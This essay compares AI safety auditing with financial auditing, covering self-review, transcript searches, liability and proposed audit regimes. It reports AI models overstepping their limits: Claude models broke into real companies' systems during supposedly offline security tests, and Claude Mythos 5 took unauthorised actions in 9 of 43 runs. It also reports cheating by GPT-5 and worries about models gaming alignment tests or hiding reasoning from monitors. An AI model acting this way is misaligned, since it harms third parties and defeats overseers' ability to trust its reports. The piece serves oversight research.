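None of these rules covers the independence of the auditor's software. An evaluator with no ties to Anthropic who uses Claude to read Claude's transcripts may still miss what Claude tends to miss. When a developer gives evaluators free tokens, its own models become the cheapest tools for auditing it, which makes this choice more tempting.

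### Approved tools and planted faults

An audit firm certifies a tool for a stated use. An auditing agent could likewise be approved, for example, for finding open sabotage but not for ruling out sabotage that looks like ordinary mistakes. No outside body approves auditing agents this way, but researchers test them on models with planted faults, and METR has tested Anthropic's internal monitoring by trying to get past it.

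Such approvals would expire quickly. A tool that reads contracts well this year will probably read next year's well too, because contracts don't become harder to read, but an auditing agent that reliably finds faults in one model may fail on a more capable successor. The models being audited may also have learned to pass the tests without becoming safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment tests.

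A search that Anthropic ran in the summer of 2026 shows both the value and the limits of known cases. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap while collecting material for METR. An audit team makes the same mistake if it scores every entry in a ledger that leaves out a subsidiary.

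Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The four known incidents are a small test of the new search. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The incidents were also very similar, since all came from security tests that the same partner had built, so finding them is weak evidence that Claude would notice a different kind of incident.

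### Repeating the work and reviewing it

AI audits should be easier to repeat than financial audits in one respect. A developer that keeps a copy of a model can run it through the same scenario a thousand times, while nobody can rerun a manufacturer's December sales.

Outsiders rarely get the chance to repeat a test of an AI model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told a conference in October that doing so may require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, according to EconoTimes. Developers guard these closely. To repeat a test of an agent, outsiders also need its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, because the harness affects how the agent behaves. Evaluators withhold material too. Cotra, who works at METR, says its report on an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face included a methods appendix but left out the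 prompts and code. In AI-assisted work, the prompts are a large part of the method. A developer could solve much of this problem by keeping the tested version on its own computers and letting a different evaluator rerun the audit there.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had the nearest equivalent to an engagement quality reviewer. Two colleagues outside the main writing team wrote an internal review, METR wrote an independent one, and Anthropic published both with the report.

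The August 2026 report has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which Claude reviews a case for the safety of Claude models. This is an extreme form of what accountants call a self-review threat, although a model can certainly spot gaps in a 186-page argument, and asking it to do so costs very little.

The timing also differs from that of an audit, in which the second reviewer finishes before the firm issues its opinion. METR's October review came out more than two months after the risk report, which covered models that Anthropic had been using since July or earlier. If METR had found a serious problem, it could have warned people, but it could not have stopped the models' release.

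### Inspection and liability

Nobody inspects AI evaluators the way the PCAOB inspects audit firms. Cotra suggests that publishing evaluators' evidence and methods can partly substitute for inspection, because outside scientists can then judge the quality of the work and a developer will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Publication is arguably better than inspection by a small board whose findings are partly secret, but it works badly when the developer redacts the best evidence. The only check on the evaluator would then be an inspector with the right to see everything.

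The names of METR's researchers appear on some reviews, so their reputations are at stake. An audit partner has far more to lose, and investors may also be able to sue the firm.

Legal liability would also give an evaluator too little reason to be careful about catastrophes. If a careless audit adds a 0.1% chance of $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million. But an evaluator with $50 million in assets can lose at most that, so its expected loss is only $50,000. Making a small nonprofit fully liable would probably just lead it to stop auditing. Holding the developer liable makes more sense because the developer has more money and more control, though even the largest company could not pay for the worst cases.

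### Where the comparison breaks down

Even if AI auditing adopted all of these safeguards, four features of financial audits would be hard to reproduce.

The most basic thing financial auditors have that AI auditors lack is a set of rules to judge against. Under the accounting rules, the manufacturer's £6 million of sales belongs in January, and two accountants who disagree can look the rules up. ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, allows such work only if the criteria for judging the subject are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. No agreed criteria of this kind exist for judging whether a model is aligned. Cotra argues that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that it is premature to talk of "auditing" them.

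Some narrower claims would already meet the standard. An accountant could check whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether its monitoring covered all internal use, and whether it added up its survey correctly. Auditors are good at finding mistakes like Anthropic's miscounted answer. These checks would make the evidence for a model's safety more trustworthy, but they wouldn't show that the model is safe.

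Financial auditing also has a record of past errors in restatements, which are slow and incomplete but give researchers thousands of cases to learn from. AI incidents are beginning to provide a similar record of open misbehaviour, because logs show what a model did. But the logs don't show a hidden goal that a model hasn't yet acted on.

Catastrophes are too rare to estimate from a sample. Suppose that none of the 481 million transcripts contains a catastrophic action and that the search couldn't have missed one. Anthropic could then be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 160 million, by the same formula that gives a sample of 59 invoices. A model that did a million similar tasks a day could still take such an action every 160 days. The estimate also assumes that future models and tasks resemble the old ones, which is least likely where the risk is greatest. Metals companies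 and banks also suffer rare disasters, but a statutory auditor doesn't have to predict them.

Finally, a developer may use its own model to audit that model's successor, whereas a financial audit client does not normally train its auditor. The older model may also have helped write the successor's code and training data, so a fault in the older model could both spread to the successor and stop the older model from detecting it there. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, as Anthropic did when its search looked for web addresses first.

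AI audits can also do harm in a way that reading a ledger can't, because a more realistic test may have to be more dangerous. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

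### Proposals for a profession

Several groups want to make this patchwork more like a profession. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of the most advanced AI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that conducting audits itself is not the institute's main aim. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers.

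*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers, defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, roughly what happens now, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The scale would show readers how much an audit covered, which METR currently has to explain at the top of each review. The paper also recommends accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, though a board for AI would need to publish findings much faster than the PCAOB does.

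The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that the large accounting firms Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance on AI products. Their likely customers are companies that want to show that a chatbot or a lending model works as intended. It is easier to write criteria for that than for whether a model has hidden goals.

A company can also have its AI management system certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. Certification shows that a developer has policies for assessing risk and follows them, but not that a particular model is safe. Similarly, an audit firm can have a good quality system and still get an audit wrong. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* lists several other efforts, including Singapore's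 AI Verify Foundation and research by US states on what independent verification organisations would need to be credible.

Governments may make outside checks compulsory. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. In the US, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

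Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and objects that it would override much state law. Anthropic also plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding and independence. Mowshowitz mentions that the company has filed to go public. US law therefore requires an independent firm to audit its accounts, but no federal law requires anyone to audit its risk report.

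Most of these arrangements concern who checks the developer and what they can see. They have much less on the AI that the checkers use:

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Rules on the auditor's own use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance reports by accounting firms | Available for some AI products | ISQM 1 applies, so the firm must manage the quality of its tools |
| Certification under ISO/IEC 42006 | In use | Mainly covers the competence and conduct of human auditors |
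| METR's team at Anthropic | Working since October | Anthropic's published criteria cover expertise and independence, not the choice of model |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | The highest level would need tools that a deceptive developer couldn't mislead |
| The three bills in Congress | Not law | None in Transformer's account |

Accounting firms have an advantage in auditing AI because ISQM 1, a quality management standard, covers all their assurance work, including the use of a language model to test a client's chatbot. It does not cover the same work when they sell it as consulting.

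### Whether AI-assisted audits can be trusted

The first reason to use AI to audit AI is scale. At five minutes each, a person would need about 770,000 hours, or some 450 years of full-time work, to review the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. Anthropic says it used agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. Outside evaluators such as METR, which has about 35 employees, also use AI because of scale. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about the test, because a model's reasoning is a poor guide if the developer has trained the model to hide things in it.

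Critics worry that the result will look like an audit without being one. Gyges calls METR's role at Anthropic "a fig leaf" and thinks real oversight has to come from a government whose powers the company can't revoke. That objection is about people and institutions, but AI tools make it more serious. With a few agents, a small team that depends on a developer's goodwill can produce a long, tidy report on millions of transcripts. The report may look much more thorough than a review by 35 people, even if the agents came from the same developer and share its models' blind spots.

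Much of this disagreement depends on whether people check the results. People can read an alarming transcript themselves, so it hardly matters whether the agent that found it was independent. Independence matters a great deal when an agent finds nothing, because nobody will read the other 481 million transcripts. The critics are therefore right that clean reports need an independent agent, and the supporters are right that there would be far fewer reports of problems without AI.

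With its new access, METR can test how reliable a clean report is. Its staff could hide 59 realistic incidents of different kinds among the transcripts without telling the people who run the search. If Claude found them all, METR could say with 95% confidence that the search catches at least 95% of incidents like those. METR could publish that figure without revealing anything that would help a competitor.
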